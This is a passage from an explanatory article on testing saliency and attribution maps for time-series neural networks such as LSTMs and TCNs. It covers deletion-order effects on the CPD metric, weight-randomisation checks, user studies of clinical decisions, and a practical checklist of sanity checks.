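The two rows for Integrated Gradients use the same scores, sorted differently. The signed order looks far better in the middle column and clearly worse in the last one. Earlier comparisons that removed cells all at once may therefore have underrated methods whose maps mix positive and negative effects. The tests in the two columns also remove different numbers of cells, though. Ten percent of the 1,536 cells in the input table is about 154, three times as many as in the CPD test.

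CPD's own weakness is that it rewards any large change in the prediction, whatever the cause. If deleting one cell creates a strange series that raises the predicted risk by 0.3, and deleting the next brings it back down, both changes count in the map's favour. The test here also sets removed cells to zero, the baseline that Integrated Gradients and TIMING use, which may give those two methods an advantage over methods that learn their own replacements.

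The order of removal can also inflate the score. For example, a network might add up the contributions of its readings and apply the logistic function to the total. If two readings contribute +3 each and two contribute −3 each, the total is 0 and the risk is 0.50.

| Order of removal | Risk after each removal | Sum of the changes in risk |
|---|---|---|
| +3, +3, −3, −3 | 0.50 → 0.05 → 0.00 → 0.05 → 0.50 | 1.00 |
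| +3, −3, +3, −3 | 0.50 → 0.05 → 0.50 → 0.05 → 0.50 | 1.81 |

All four readings are equally important, but the alternating order scores 81% higher because it keeps returning the network to the range where it responds most. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that alternating signs can inflate CPD and advise against using signs to arrange the order. But a ranking by absolute size can still alternate signs by chance, while the signed order removes positive cells first. Alternation may therefore explain part of the gap between 0.342 and 0.248.

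### Randomising the weights

The tests so far check whether a map marks the right cells. A more basic requirement is that the map depends on what the network has learned. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues introduced a test of this that replaces the trained weights with random ones, recomputes the map and compares it with the original. Turbé and colleagues cite the finding that some methods produced maps that appealed to experts but didn't depend on the model.

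If the map hardly changes when the network's weights are randomized, it can't show what the network learned in training. But a change is only a minimum requirement, since a wrong map can also depend on the weights.

For time series, some similarity between the two maps is normal. If a linear model has weights of 2 and −1 for two readings with values of 5 and 0.1, gradient × input gives the first reading 99% of the total absolute importance. With both weights replaced by 1, the first reading still gets 98% because its value is much larger.

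The architecture also shapes both maps, as with the TCN's uneven lags, so the comparison should use many random copies rather than one. Schröder and colleagues suggest measuring only structural similarity, which is essentially the correlation between the two maps, because the rest of the usual image-similarity measure compares brightness and contrast.

### Whether maps help people decide

None of these tests shows whether a map helps anyone make a better decision, and neither does expert approval. Turbé and colleagues report that a Shapley map for an ECG marked a feature that cardiologists use to diagnose a blocked conduction pathway in the heart. The map also revealed that the network relied almost entirely on one of the 12 leads, although the usual diagnostic criteria include others. That is useful to a developer, but it doesn't show that a cardiologist with the map would make fewer mistakes.

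A study of that question would have to measure decisions. Some doctors could see only the prediction, some the prediction with its map, and some the prediction with another patient's map. The cases should include wrong predictions, because a convincing map might lead doctors to accept them. If the mismatched map changed decisions as much as the real one, any benefit would not come from the information in the map.

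### What to run before trusting a map

For a particular LSTM or TCN, a careful user could work through these checks:

1. **Check the accuracy.** If the network is close to guessing on new data, its maps have nothing useful to explain. Accuracy on each type of case matters too, as the LSTM's failure on phase shows.
2. **Check how far back the network can see.** For a TCN, confirm that every input cell outside the receptive field scores exactly zero. For an LSTM, multiply the forget gates over the stay, then replace the whole early stretch.
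3. **Randomise the weights.** Compare the map with maps from perhaps 20 untrained copies, and distrust any peaks that appear in both.
4. **Plant a signal in realistic data.** Add a known pattern to real series whose labels have been shuffled, train the same architecture, and apply the same explanation method. Try early and late positions, a single variable, and a relationship between two variables.
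5. **Delete cells in more than one way.** Use at least two kinds of replacement, such as averages and values from similar patients. Compare the map with random rankings and with one that simply puts the latest readings first.
6. **Look for rhythms.** If the importance is spread thinly over the whole series, try a counterfactual or a map of frequencies.

The fourth check tests the explanation method on a new network, so it can show which mistakes to expect but can't prove that a map of the original network is right. If the method misses early signals in an LSTM that clearly uses them, a low score for the first day of a real patient's stay is weak evidence that the original network ignored that day.
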